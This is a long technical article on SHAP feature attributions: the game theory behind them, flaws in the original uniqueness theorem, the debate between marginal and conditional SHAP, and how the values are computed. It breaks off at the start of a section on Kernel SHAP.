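# SHAP as a global explanation of a model, and whether it shows how the model works

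## What SHAP values are, and three meanings of "how a model works"

SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, is a method for explaining a predictive model's output. It takes a single output, such as the risk score a bank's software gives a loan applicant, and divides that number among the model's inputs. The rule for the division comes from cooperative game theory, where the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1951 as a fair way to share a joint payoff among players. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) gave the method its name and its best-known theoretical defence. The paper had over 29,000 citations on Google Scholar when *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) re-examined its proofs.

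A model here is a function that takes a list of input values, called features, and returns a number such as a price or a probability. A bank's model might have an applicant's income, age and payment history as features. If the function is short enough, people can read it, and no separate explanation could improve on that. SHAP is one of many methods intended to explain models that are too large to read, such as a forest of several hundred decision trees or a large neural network.

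SHAP values are local explanations, meaning that each set of values accounts for the model's output on one input. A global explanation accounts for the model's behaviour over many inputs. People make one from SHAP values by computing them for many inputs and combining them, usually by averaging their absolute values. Many then take the result as showing how the model works. Whether it does depends partly on how SHAP values are calculated and partly on what "how the model works" means.

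### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has a set $N$ of $n$ players and a function $v$ that gives the payoff $v(S)$ each group $S$ of players could earn without the others. The empty group earns nothing. If everybody takes part, the players have to split the payoff $v(N)$. Splitting it is difficult because what a player adds depends on who is already there. For example, a left glove is worthless until somebody brings a right one.

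Shapley's solution is to imagine the players joining one at a time. Each player gets credit for the rise in payoff at the moment of joining, and the Shapley value is the average of that credit over every order in which the players could have joined:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket holds player $i$'s marginal contribution to the group $S$. Of the $n!$ possible orders of the players, the fraction in front gives the share in which exactly the players in $S$ come before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the players before $i$ and $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the resulting value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random".

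One could split a payoff in plenty of other ways. The case for this one is a uniqueness proof. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, set out the conditions in their usual form:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N)$.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
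- Additivity: if two games are added together, each player's share is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

Only the Shapley value meets all four. (Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three, because its version of efficiency covers the dummy condition as well.)

Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, proved the same result in a second way that matters more for SHAP. Young replaced the dummy and additivity conditions with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's share not fall if the game changes so that the player's marginal contribution to every group rises or stays the same. The Shapley value is the only division that is efficient, symmetric and strongly monotonic. The proof breaks each game into simple pieces. In each piece, a set of players earns a fixed sum if all of them take part and nothing otherwise. Symmetry forces those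 players to split the sum equally, which becomes important below.

### A worked example

SHAP treats a prediction as a game in which the features are the players and the model's output is the payoff. Most models need a value for every feature, so they can't directly give an output when, for example, only the income is known. A value function fills this gap by assigning an output to each set of known features. SHAP's value function holds the known features at their actual values and averages the model's output as the unknown ones vary. Researchers disagree about how the unknown features should vary. Marginal SHAP fills them in without regard to the known features, while conditional SHAP takes the known features into account. The two versions give the same values when the features are independent.

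Take a risk score with two such features:

$$f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is 1 if the applicant has high debt and 0 otherwise. The two features are independent, and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The score is 10 for an applicant with neither, 12 for one with only high debt, 14 for one with only a missed payment, and 22 for one with both. A missed payment therefore adds 4 for an applicant with low debt and 10 for one with high debt. The term $6ab$ is an interaction, a part of the output that depends on the two features jointly.

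Knowing nothing about an applicant, one would expect the average of the four scores, 14.5. This is the base value. Now consider an applicant with $a = b = 1$, whose score is 22. With only the missed payment known, the expected score is the average of 14 and 22, which is 18. With only the high debt known, it is the average of 12 and 22, which is 17. Two features can join in two orders:

| Joining order | Expected score | Credit to $a$ (missed payment) | Credit to $b$ (high debt) |
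|---|---|---|---|
| $a$, then $b$ | 14.5 → 18 → 22 | 3.5 | 4 |
| $b$, then $a$ | 14.5 → 17 → 22 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | | 4.25 | 3.25 |

The SHAP values are 4.25 and 3.25. They sum to 7.5, the distance from the base value to the applicant's score.

These numbers are easy to misread. If the applicant had paid on time ($a = 0$, $b = 1$), the score would drop from 22 to 12, a fall of 10, not 4.25. The 4.25 is not a coefficient of the model either. Even without the interaction, SHAP measures each feature from its average, so in the plain sum $10 + 4a + 2b$, a missed payment has a coefficient of 4 but a SHAP value of 4 × (1 − 0.5) = 2. One reviewer of Lundberg and Lee's NIPS 2017 paper was puzzled that the method does not return a model of simple 0/1 features unchanged.

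### Shapley values for predictions before SHAP

Štrumbelj and Kononenko had applied the Shapley value to single predictions seven years before the SHAP paper. They wanted to fix a fault in existing general-purpose methods, which hid one feature at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. In the logical expression "1 OR 1", for example, the result is still certain to be 1 when either value is hidden alone. These methods therefore give both values zero credit, although together they determine the result.

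Looking at all the subsets fixes the fault. When both values are hidden and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the chance of a result of 1 is 3/4. Knowing either value, or both, raises that chance to 1. The Shapley value splits this increase of 1/4 equally, giving 1/8 to each.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko derived the formula in an unusual way that also shows how it handles interactions. They defined the contribution of each subset of features as whatever it adds beyond the contributions of all the smaller subsets inside it. They then divided each subset's contribution equally among its features and proved that each feature's total is its Shapley value. In the risk score, $a$ alone contributes 3.5, $b$ alone contributes 2.5, and the pair contributes the remaining 1.5. Half of 1.5 goes to each feature, which again gives 4.25 for $a$ and 3.25 for $b$.

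The pair's contribution is only 1.5, although the coefficient on $ab$ is 6. The base value already includes 1.5 of the 6, because a quarter of applicants have both features. Learning $a$ alone adds another 1.5, because half of the applicants with a missed payment also have high debt. Learning $b$ alone adds 1.5 in the same way. The remaining 1.5 depends on knowing both $a$ and $b$.

Lundberg and Lee (2016), in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, presented their approach as an extension of Štrumbelj's. Their 2017 paper, which made SHAP famous, mainly added a framework that covered other methods, and a theorem about that framework.

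### Lundberg and Lee's framework

Lundberg and Lee begin by treating an explanation as a small model in its own right. For one input, it has the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i$$

where each $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, and $M$ is the number of features. They call any method that produces such a sum an additive feature attribution method. For the applicant above the explanation model is $14.5 + 4.25z'_a + 3.25z'_b$. It is exact when both features are present and when both are absent. In between it is an approximation: with only $a$ present it gives 18.75, where the value function gives 18.

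Six existing methods have this form. They differ in how they handle an absent feature and how they compute the $\phi_i$.

LIME, or local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, perturbs the input many times and fits a weighted linear regression to the model's outputs. It removes a word from text by deleting it, and a patch from an image by replacing it with the average colour of its neighbours. With a different weighting, the regression returns Shapley values, and Lundberg and Lee named this version Kernel SHAP. DeepLIFT works backwards through a neural network and compares each input with a reference value that the user picks as typical. Layer-wise relevance propagation is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activations of all neurons set to zero.

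The other three already used game theory. Shapley regression values compare linear models trained on every subset of the features. Shapley sampling values, from later work by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, avoid this retraining by replacing absent features with values drawn from the training data. Quantitative Input Influence is a broader framework that includes a nearly identical sampling method.

Lundberg and Lee then set out three properties that a good method of this family should have. Local accuracy, which is the same as efficiency, requires $\phi_0$ and the values assigned to the features to add up to the model's output for the input. Missingness requires that a feature absent from the original input get a value of zero, so it has no effect when every feature is present, as in the risk score. Consistency is the same as Young's strong monotonicity. If a model changes so that a feature's contribution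 rises or stays the same whichever other features are present, the value assigned to that feature must not fall.

They prove that only one additive explanation has all three properties, and that its $\phi_i$ are the Shapley values. They conclude that any method in the family that isn't based on Shapley values must violate local accuracy or consistency. SHAP values are the Shapley values of a model's expected output given the known features.

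### What the theorem assumes

Young's result needs symmetry, which is not among the three properties. Consistency does not imply symmetry, though Lundberg and Lee held that it did and that symmetry was therefore redundant. Aaron Fisher showed in *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information* that any weighting of the joining orders satisfies the theorem's conditions, as long as the weights are non-negative and sum to one. For example, if the missed payment always joins first in the risk score, the values are 3.5 for the missed payment and 4 for high debt. These values sum to 7.5 and respect consistency, but they make high debt the larger contributor, while SHAP makes it the smaller.

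van Batenburg reached the same conclusion with an explicit counterexample. Two features each raise the output from 0 to 1 on their own and to 3 together, so that nothing distinguishes them. A rule that removes them in a fixed order gives one feature 2 and the other 1, and it still satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency. The Shapley value gives 1.5 to each.

Fisher gives a reason to think that weighting the orders equally matters in practice. Doctors examine a sore arm before they order an X-ray. The examination can change the estimated chance of a fracture a great deal when it comes first, but hardly at all once the X-ray is in. SHAP gives both orders equal weight, although one of them almost never happens, so it can understate the examination's practical value. Someone who knows the usual order might reasonably give it more weight, while someone who doesn't has good grounds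 for weighting the orders equally. Either way, the equal weighting is a decision about how to treat features, and it comes from outside the model. In the risk score, every weighting gives at least 3.5 to $a$ and 2.5 to $b$, so the choice affects only how they split the 1.5 that belongs to the pair.

The formula printed with the theorem also wrongly applies the weights meant for groups without feature $i$ to groups that include it. In van Batenburg's example with three features, one of them absent, the output is 2 above the base value, but the attributions from the printed formula add up to only 1. When all features are present, the formula contains the factorial of −1, which is undefined. This is more a misprint than a flaw in the idea, since the paper containing the theorem gives the right weights where it describes Shapley regression values. Van Batenburg proves a corrected theorem that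 adds symmetry and applies both symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present.

The repaired theorem still makes a larger assumption, that the way of handling absent features is fixed. Two people who fill in the unknown values differently define two different games, each with its own unique Shapley values, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer either game. Uniqueness is therefore a weaker argument for SHAP than it sounds, because it only determines how to divide a total once every subset of features has an agreed output.

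Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with how people assign credit. In one test, a sickness score was 5 for a fever or a cough alone, 2 for both and 0 for neither, and 30 people divided the score of 2 between the two symptoms. In another, three men earned a joint profit equal to the best of their scores, which were 5, 4 and 0, and 52 people divided the $5 among them. The most common answers agreed much better with SHAP than with LIME or DeepLIFT. A NIPS reviewer objected that these cases favoured SHAP and proposed one that would not, a unit in an image network that outputs zero unless the picture matches some pattern well enough. When it outputs zero, a person might give no pixel any credit, while SHAP may give positive values to pixels that resemble the pattern and negative values to the rest. The reviewer later recorded that Lundberg and Lee had addressed the concerns.

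The participants in the experiment knew the rule from the start, so the result shows only that people who understand a simple model tend to split credit roughly as Shapley did. The experiment did not test whether someone who does not understand a model can learn how it works from the split.

### Three senses of "how a model works"

*Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, a chapter of Biecek and Burzykowski's textbook on explaining models, distinguishes splitting credit from understanding a model. Game theory deals with distributing a payoff among players, while someone studying a model wants to know how the variables affect the prediction and need not insist on a separate share for each. The chapter's example is a model that predicts survival on the Titanic, applied to an eight-year-old boy in first class. His age raises his predicted chance of survival in every sampled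 joining order. The contributions of his fare and travel class change sign from one order to another because the two interact, so the chapter advises caution with their small positive averages (0.014 for fare and 0.025 for class).

Whether such an average describes the model poorly depends on what someone wants to know. People use "how the model works" to mean at least three different things.

Reliance is the weakest of the three meanings. It covers which inputs the output depends on, and how much. For the risk score, one might report that a missed payment raises it by 7 on average and high debt raises it by 5.

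The input–output rule is how the output changes as the inputs change. Someone who knows it can say what the model would return for an applicant they have not seen. The statement about reliance is not enough for this, because it also fits another model, $8.5 + 7a + 5b$, which has the same average output and the same average effects of 7 and 5. In that model a missed payment always adds 7, while in the risk score it adds 4 or 10, depending on debt.

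Internal computation means the steps inside the model that produce the output. Even a complete input–output rule does not determine these steps. One program could compute the risk score by multiplying and adding. A second could store the four scores 10, 12, 14 and 22 in a table and look them up. A third, a small neural network, could have a hidden unit that is active only when both features are 1 and then adds 6 to the score. All three would return the same score for every applicant.

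Surveys of the field make similar distinctions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) separates input attribution and behavioural methods from mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal representations and computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists SHAP among the local attribution methods. This classification doesn't determine how much a reader can recover from a particular set of SHAP values about how the model works, in any of the three senses.

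One can always record a network's internal computation by writing down every arithmetic operation it performs on a given input. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) accepts such a trace as an explanation, and even as a formal proof that this input gives this output, but considers it too long and unilluminating to be a good explanation. A useful account has to be more selective. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) proposes combining an algorithm that tracks what the network does with a mapping that locates the algorithm's parts in the network. For the small network above, the algorithm would include the step "check whether both features are 1", and the mapping would locate that step in the hidden unit.

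Philosophers have drawn finer distinctions. According to *Contextual Trust* (2023), Kathleen Creel distinguishes a system's algorithm, the code that implements it, and a particular run of that code on particular hardware. All three concern internal computation rather than the input–output rule. A list of a model's inputs and outputs, however long, does not by itself describe its code.

Which sense matters depends on who is asking. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, illustrates this with a loan-risk system much like the one above. The bank teller who enters an applicant's details has to know what the input variables are and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the system has to find, and sometimes change, the parts inside it that turn those inputs into a score. An auditor looking for a forbidden input would be asking about reliance, and an applicant who wonders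 what a paid bill would have changed is asking about the rule. A chart of SHAP values could serve one of these people well and mislead another, so each choice made in producing the chart has to be judged separately for each of the three senses.

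## Choosing what to explain and what counts as a missing feature

To compute a SHAP value, someone has to choose which output is the payoff, which features or groups of features are the players, which background data supply the unknown values, and which value function to use. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, showed that 26 explanation methods differ only in how they remove features, which model behaviour they examine and how they summarise the effect. SHAP always uses the Shapley value as the summary but leaves the other two choices open. Many users accept their software's defaults, although each of these decisions can change the size, order or sign of the values for the same model.

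### The output and its scale

Many classifiers compute log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then convert them to a probability $p$. The conversion never changes which of two inputs scores higher, but it shrinks differences near 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but from 0.990 only to 0.996.

Explaining a model's probability instead of its log-odds can reverse the ranking of its features. *How a squashing function can effect feature importance*, an example from the SHAP software package, uses a toy model that adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0, which happens half the time, and 100 if feature B is above 1.5, which happens about 7% of the time. For an input where neither condition holds, the exact SHAP values on the log-odds scale are −0.5 for A and −6.7 for B. On the probability scale they are −0.11 for A and −0.03 for B, because even adding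 100 to the log-odds can't raise the probability above 1.

The scale also determines whether there is an interaction. In log-odds, A adds 1 whatever B is, but in probability it adds 0.23 when B is low and almost nothing when B is high. So a chart of SHAP values in probabilities can show interactions that are not in the model's arithmetic. The SHAP package's explainer for tree models uses the "raw" setting by default, which explains the trees' own output. For many classifiers, that output is in log-odds. A reader can usually tell the scale from the base value. For example, a base value of −2 cannot be a probability.

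The payoff can also be the model's loss, a measure of how wrong a prediction is. The SHAP values then add up to the loss on each input and break the model's performance down by feature, which helps to find features that damage its accuracy. These values depend on the true answer as well as on the model. Suppose the risk score from the previous section predicts some quantity and gives 22 for the applicant with a missed payment and high debt. If the true figure is 20, learning the two features cuts the squared error from 30.25 to 4. The missed payment gets 15.625 of the improvement, and high debt gets 10.625. If the true figure is 14.5, the same as the base value, learning the two features makes the prediction worse, and both get negative credit.

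### The players

A categorical feature such as home ownership usually enters a model as several columns of zeros and ones, one for each category. Few readers want a separate SHAP value for "does not rent". Software from Seldon, a machine-learning company, can combine these columns and return a single SHAP value for the feature.

Adding up the SHAP values of several columns can give a different result from treating those columns as one player. Suppose a model multiplies three features, $f = x_1x_2x_3$, and we compare an input of all ones with a background of all zeros. The output rises from 0 to 1 only when all three features are known, so each gets 1/3, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ together get 2/3. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are treated as one player, there are only two players, and the pair gets 1/2. Both figures are valid, but when a group interacts with other features, its share depends on how finely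 it is divided, so a variable with many columns can look more important than it would as a single player.

### The background data

SHAP values explain why an output differs from the average over the background data, so a different background means a different comparison. For the applicant with a score of 22, three backgrounds give three answers:

| Background applicants | Base value | Missed payment | High debt |
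|---|---|---|---|
| All four kinds equally | 14.5 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| Neither a missed payment nor high debt | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| High debt, half with a missed payment | 17 | 5 | 0 |

The zero in the last row is correct, because high debt cannot explain why this applicant scores above other people with high debt. The zero does not mean that the model ignores debt.

Users sometimes need a narrow background. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, give the example of explaining an older man's predicted risk of death relative to other older men. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, suggest explaining a refused loan with a background that matches the applicant on everything the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant can change.

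The background can be as small as a single row, called a baseline. A row of zeros is a common but often arbitrary choice. Chen and colleagues describe a linear model of height, weight and gender, applied to a man. With a baseline of zeros, gender gets an attribution of 0 if male is coded as 0 and −10 if female is coded as 0, although the two models make identical predictions. A baseline of averages removes this problem but compares the man with somebody half male and half female. Using many real rows as baselines and averaging the results avoids both problems.

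### Marginal and conditional SHAP

The most disputed choice is the value function. Let $x$ be the input, $X$ a random row of the background data, $S$ the set of known features and $\bar S$ the rest. Marginal SHAP uses

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

and conditional SHAP uses

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

The marginal version replaces the known features in many background rows with the input's values, then averages the model's output over the modified rows. The conditional version averages the model's output only over rows that already match the input on the known features. In practice few rows match exactly, so the conditional version needs a separate model of how the features vary together.

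Marginal SHAP takes the values of all the unknown features from the same row, so it breaks only their link to the known features. Some older methods draw each unknown feature separately. Sundararajan and Najmi show the difference with $f = x_1x_2$, where both features are 0 in half the rows and 1 in the other half. The average output over real rows is 0.5, but separate draws give 0.25, so even the base value changes.

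The simplest case that separates marginal from conditional SHAP has one feature that is a copy of another. Let the model be $f = x_1$. Let $x_2$ always equal $x_1$, and let both be +1 or −1 with equal chance. The model never reads $x_2$. For the input (+1, +1), the expected outputs are:

| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 1 |
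| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two versions disagree only when $x_2$ alone is known. Marginal SHAP still averages over $x_1$ being +1 or −1, which gives an output of 0. So $x_1$ contributes 1 whether it is revealed first or second, $x_2$ contributes nothing, and their values are 1 and 0. Conditional SHAP sets $x_1$ equal to its copy, $x_2$, which gives an output of 1. Whichever feature is revealed first therefore contributes 1 and the other contributes nothing, so each gets 0.5. For the input (−1, −1), the signs reverse. The mean absolute SHAP values over the whole dataset are therefore 1 and 0 for marginal SHAP, and 0.5 and 0.5 for conditional SHAP.

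This effect is smaller when the correlation is weaker. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) study the model $x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with normally distributed features that average 0. Marginal SHAP gives the features 1, 2 and 3 whatever their correlations. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ have correlation $\rho$, conditional SHAP gives them $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$, which both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

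The name SHAP covers both versions because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional expectation but approximated it with the marginal expectation. The conditional expectation is hard to compute, so they assumed that the features are independent, which makes the two equal. For linear models, they simplified further by replacing each unknown feature with its average. Kernel SHAP, their general-purpose method, uses the marginal version in practice, so its output may differ from the SHAP values they defined.

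Tree SHAP, the fast method for tree models, has a setting that follows the branches in proportion to how much data went down each one. Covert and colleagues classify this as a rough approximation of the conditional version, but one that matches no actual distribution of the data.

Papers use the word "interventional" inconsistently. Many use it for marginal SHAP, but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a version that needs a causal model of the features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy" and lists some leading advocates of each version as supporters of the other.

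### The case for leaving unused features at zero

In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that Lundberg and Lee's approximation was right and their definition wrong. They use the copied-feature example, coded as 0 and 1, to show that conditional SHAP gives credit to a feature that cannot affect the output.

They make a causal argument that distinguishes an applicant's real debt from the number in the program's "debt" field. Debt and missed payments may have a common cause in the real world, but somebody can overwrite one field in the program without changing the other, and the fields cause the output. To find the effect of setting some fields, one should therefore use the marginal expectation, which lets the remaining fields vary as they usually do, without inferring anything about them from the fields one has set. Because the argument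 concerns only the program, it doesn't depend on how debt and missed payments affect each other in the world.

Janzing and colleagues also tested both versions on linear models and found marginal SHAP much closer to the true attribution. This adds little to the argument, because they defined a feature's true attribution as its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is exactly the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model.

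Sundararajan and Najmi reach a similar position through axioms. Conditional SHAP satisfies Shapley's dummy condition for players, because the copy $x_2$ adds something when it joins first in the game that conditional SHAP defines. Sundararajan and Najmi want the condition to apply to the model, so that a feature that never changes $f$ gets zero. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and it used three of the ten features. Conditional SHAP, computed from exactly matching rows, also gave credit to the other seven.

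They also found that if every value in a patient's record is unique to that patient, all features get equal credit. Any one feature is then enough to identify the patient, so the first feature added gets all the credit, and averaging over every possible order gives each feature the same share. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data produced this result. The problem comes from using exact matches to estimate the conditional expectation, and it does not arise if one knows the true distribution. Treating similar rows as matches reduces the problem, but the Shapley values then depend on how similar the rows have to be.

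"The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation" proposes Baseline Shapley, which fills in unknown features from one chosen row, the baseline. The paper proves that this is the only method that meets a list of conditions on the model itself, including the paper's version of the dummy condition. Marginal SHAP averages Baseline Shapley over the background data and also meets this version of the dummy condition. The proof takes the baseline as given, so the user still has to choose what to compare the input with.

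### The case against impossible inputs

Overwriting some fields and leaving others produces combinations that may never occur. In the copied-feature example, marginal SHAP runs the model on (+1, −1), an impossible input. For a photograph, it combines some pixels of one picture with the rest of another. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) objects that the model was not trained on such inputs and that its output on them may be meaningless.

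The objection is strongest when the features are closely related. For example, $h = 6x_1 - 5x_2$ agrees with $f = x_1$ on every input that can occur, because $x_2$ always equals $x_1$. Conditional SHAP gives global scores of 0.5 and 0.5 for both models, while marginal SHAP gives 1 and 0 for $f$ but 6 and 5 for $h$. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that a model can match the true function perfectly on real data and still get very different marginal values from it, and a developer can exploit this difference to hide a model's dependence on a sensitive feature. Marginal SHAP describes $h$ correctly as a formula, but the disagreement is over whether the formula matters for inputs that never occur.

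Frye and colleagues tested marginal and conditional SHAP on a detector of unusual data points. Each ordinary point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value that was either 0 or 1. In each outlier, the first five features followed the opposite value, so a correct explanation should give those five the most credit. Marginal SHAP failed for a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP failed because mixing two ordinary points can produce a point whose features disagree, which the detector rightly flags as an outlier. The marginal values correctly reflected how the detector treated these mixtures, but they did not explain what was odd about the original point.

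In another test, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest to predict LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They also trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the ten features and measured how much accuracy each feature added. These gains closely matched the original forest's conditional SHAP values. So with an accurate model, conditional SHAP measures how informative a feature is about the outcome. This is largely a fact about the data, and another accurate model that works quite differently would give much the same values.

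Covert and colleagues make this case theoretically. They prove that if a model's output estimates a probability given all the features, only the conditional expectation extends it to subsets of the features in a way that obeys the laws of probability for the data. In the copied-feature example, someone who knows that $x_2$ is +1 and still thinks $x_1$ could be −1 is wrong about the data. The proof therefore shows how a rational forecaster with partial information should use the model, but it doesn't show which inputs the model uses. Covert and colleagues accept that marginal SHAP may be preferable for users interested in how the model calculates its predictions.

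### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. Marginal SHAP is "true to the model" because it credits only features the model uses, while conditional SHAP is "true to the data" because it accounts for the correlations among the features.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model of five-year mortality, trained on a US health survey of 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference but not body mass index. When they added body mass index to the features being scored, marginal SHAP gave it zero credit, but conditional SHAP gave it some and gave the other four features less than before, although the model had not changed.

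As an example where explanations should be true to the model, they used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value and changed up to ten of them, in that order, to their average values. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking than with the conditional one. The marginal ranking was almost certain to do better, because the model was linear in the log-odds, so moving a feature to its average changes the output by exactly its marginal SHAP value. The result still shows what an applicant loses by following the conditional ranking, which can lead them to change a feature the model doesn't use.

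To test explanations meant to be true to the data, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Ranking genes by conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal SHAP, because conditional SHAP also credited genes that the lasso had dropped. However, marginal SHAP did about as well when applied to an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. The elastic net took seconds to fit, whereas the conditional calculation took six hours. A researcher who wants to learn about genes may do better to change the model than the value function.

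*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025) mainly use the conditional version in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, and they meet the same problem with an agent that follows road signs. The explanation of the agent depends on what one assumes it does when part of a sign is missing.

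### Causal and asymmetric versions

Conditional SHAP treats a correlation between $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same way whether $x_1$ causes $x_2$, $x_2$ causes $x_1$, or something else causes both. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a value function that distinguishes these cases. It is based on what would happen if someone set the known features to their values in the real world and the effects spread to the unknown ones. A feature then gets credit for its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through other features.

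If $x_2$ causes $x_1$ in the copied-feature example, setting $x_2$ also sets $x_1$, and the values are 0.5 and 0.5, as in conditional SHAP. If $x_1$ causes $x_2$, or if both have a common cause, setting $x_2$ does not change $x_1$, and the values are 1 and 0, as in marginal SHAP.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and two other colleagues proposed in 2019, keep the conditional value function but use only joining orders in which causes come before their effects. This gives up the symmetry condition. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, then $x_2$ always joins first and gets all the credit, even though the model uses only $x_1$. That result makes sense for tracing an outcome to its origin in the world, but makes very little sense for debugging the model.

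Both versions need a diagram of which features cause which. In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues note that nobody has one in the vast majority of applications, and they recommend choosing between marginal and conditional SHAP instead.

### Matching the choice to the question

Reliance can mean two things, which call for different value functions. An auditor who wants to know whether a lender's model uses the applicant's sex as an input needs marginal SHAP, which gives zero to any feature the model does not use. An auditor who suspects that the model treats men and women differently through their jobs and incomes may learn more from conditional SHAP, which can credit sex even if it is not an input. That credit justifies further investigation but doesn't confirm the suspicion, because conditional SHAP would also credit any harmless feature that is correlated with one the model uses. In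 the mortality model, body mass index got credit because it is correlated with waist circumference.

When the goal is to explain the model's input–output rule, conditional SHAP can mislead even about the direction of a feature's effect. Sundararajan and Najmi give the model $f = 100x + y$, with three equally likely inputs, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising $y$ always raises the output. Yet conditional SHAP gives $y$ a value of −7.9 at (1, 1) and +16.1 at (1, 0), because $x$ is always 1 when $y$ is 0. A reader would conclude that $y$ lowers the output. Marginal SHAP gives +0.33 and −0.67, which have the right signs. Marginal SHAP is the better choice for this purpose, computed on whichever output scale the reader wants to predict, provided the model behaves sensibly on the mixed inputs.

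No value function reveals the internal computation, because they all use only the model's outputs. Two programs that compute the same function have the same marginal SHAP values, and conditional SHAP cannot distinguish $f = x_1$ from $f = x_2$ when the two features are copies. Changing the payoff can reveal a little about the internal computation. Covert and colleagues point out that one can explain a hidden layer or any other intermediate quantity in the same way as a final output. For the small network in the previous section, SHAP values for the hidden unit would show that it depends on both the missed payment and high debt, but not how it combines them or what the rest of the network does with the result.

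Users can often check for signs of a poor choice. If a feature has a large value but changing it never changes the output, the values are probably conditional. If two models agree on nearly all real inputs but have very different marginal values, the difference comes from inputs that do not occur, and looking at some of the mixed rows will usually show how implausible they are. If the ranking changes when one switches from log-odds to probability, or from one reasonable background to another, it shows which features matter only for a particular scale and background, and readers can't tell which ones were used unless the chart states them.

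## Computing the values and checking their error

The payoff, players, background data and value function determine the SHAP values, but computing those values takes a lot of arithmetic because the Shapley formula uses the payoff of every subset of features. Each new feature doubles the number of subsets, since it can be added to or left out of each existing one. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, 30 have about a billion, and 79 have about 6 × 10²³. In marginal SHAP, the payoff of a subset is an average over background rows, so a background of 100 rows requires 100 model runs per subset.

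No known method avoids this growth for every kind of model, so one can either estimate the values from a sample of subsets or use the structure of a particular kind of model. Linear models are the easiest because their marginal SHAP values follow directly from the coefficients and the features' averages.

### Sampling joining orders

The simplest estimation method follows the definition of the Shapley value. It draws a random joining order for the features and a random background row, then runs the model on that row. It replaces the row's values with the input's, one feature at a time in that order, and runs the model after each replacement. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when its value goes in. The method repeats this many times and averages each feature's credits. With $M$ features, each order takes $M + 1$ model runs and gives one estimate for every feature.

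In the risk score with independent features, the missed payment gets a credit of 3.5 in one feature order and 5 in the other. These credits have a standard deviation of 0.75 around the true value of 4.25, so an average over 100 random orders is typically off by about 0.075. Halving that error takes 400 orders, because sampling error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Choosing background rows at random adds more variation.

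Running each feature order and its reverse often greatly reduces the estimation error. The risk score has only two orders, and each is the reverse of the other, so a single pair gives the exact values.

### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP estimates all the values together by regression. It looks for the additive explanation that best fits the payoffs of the subsets:

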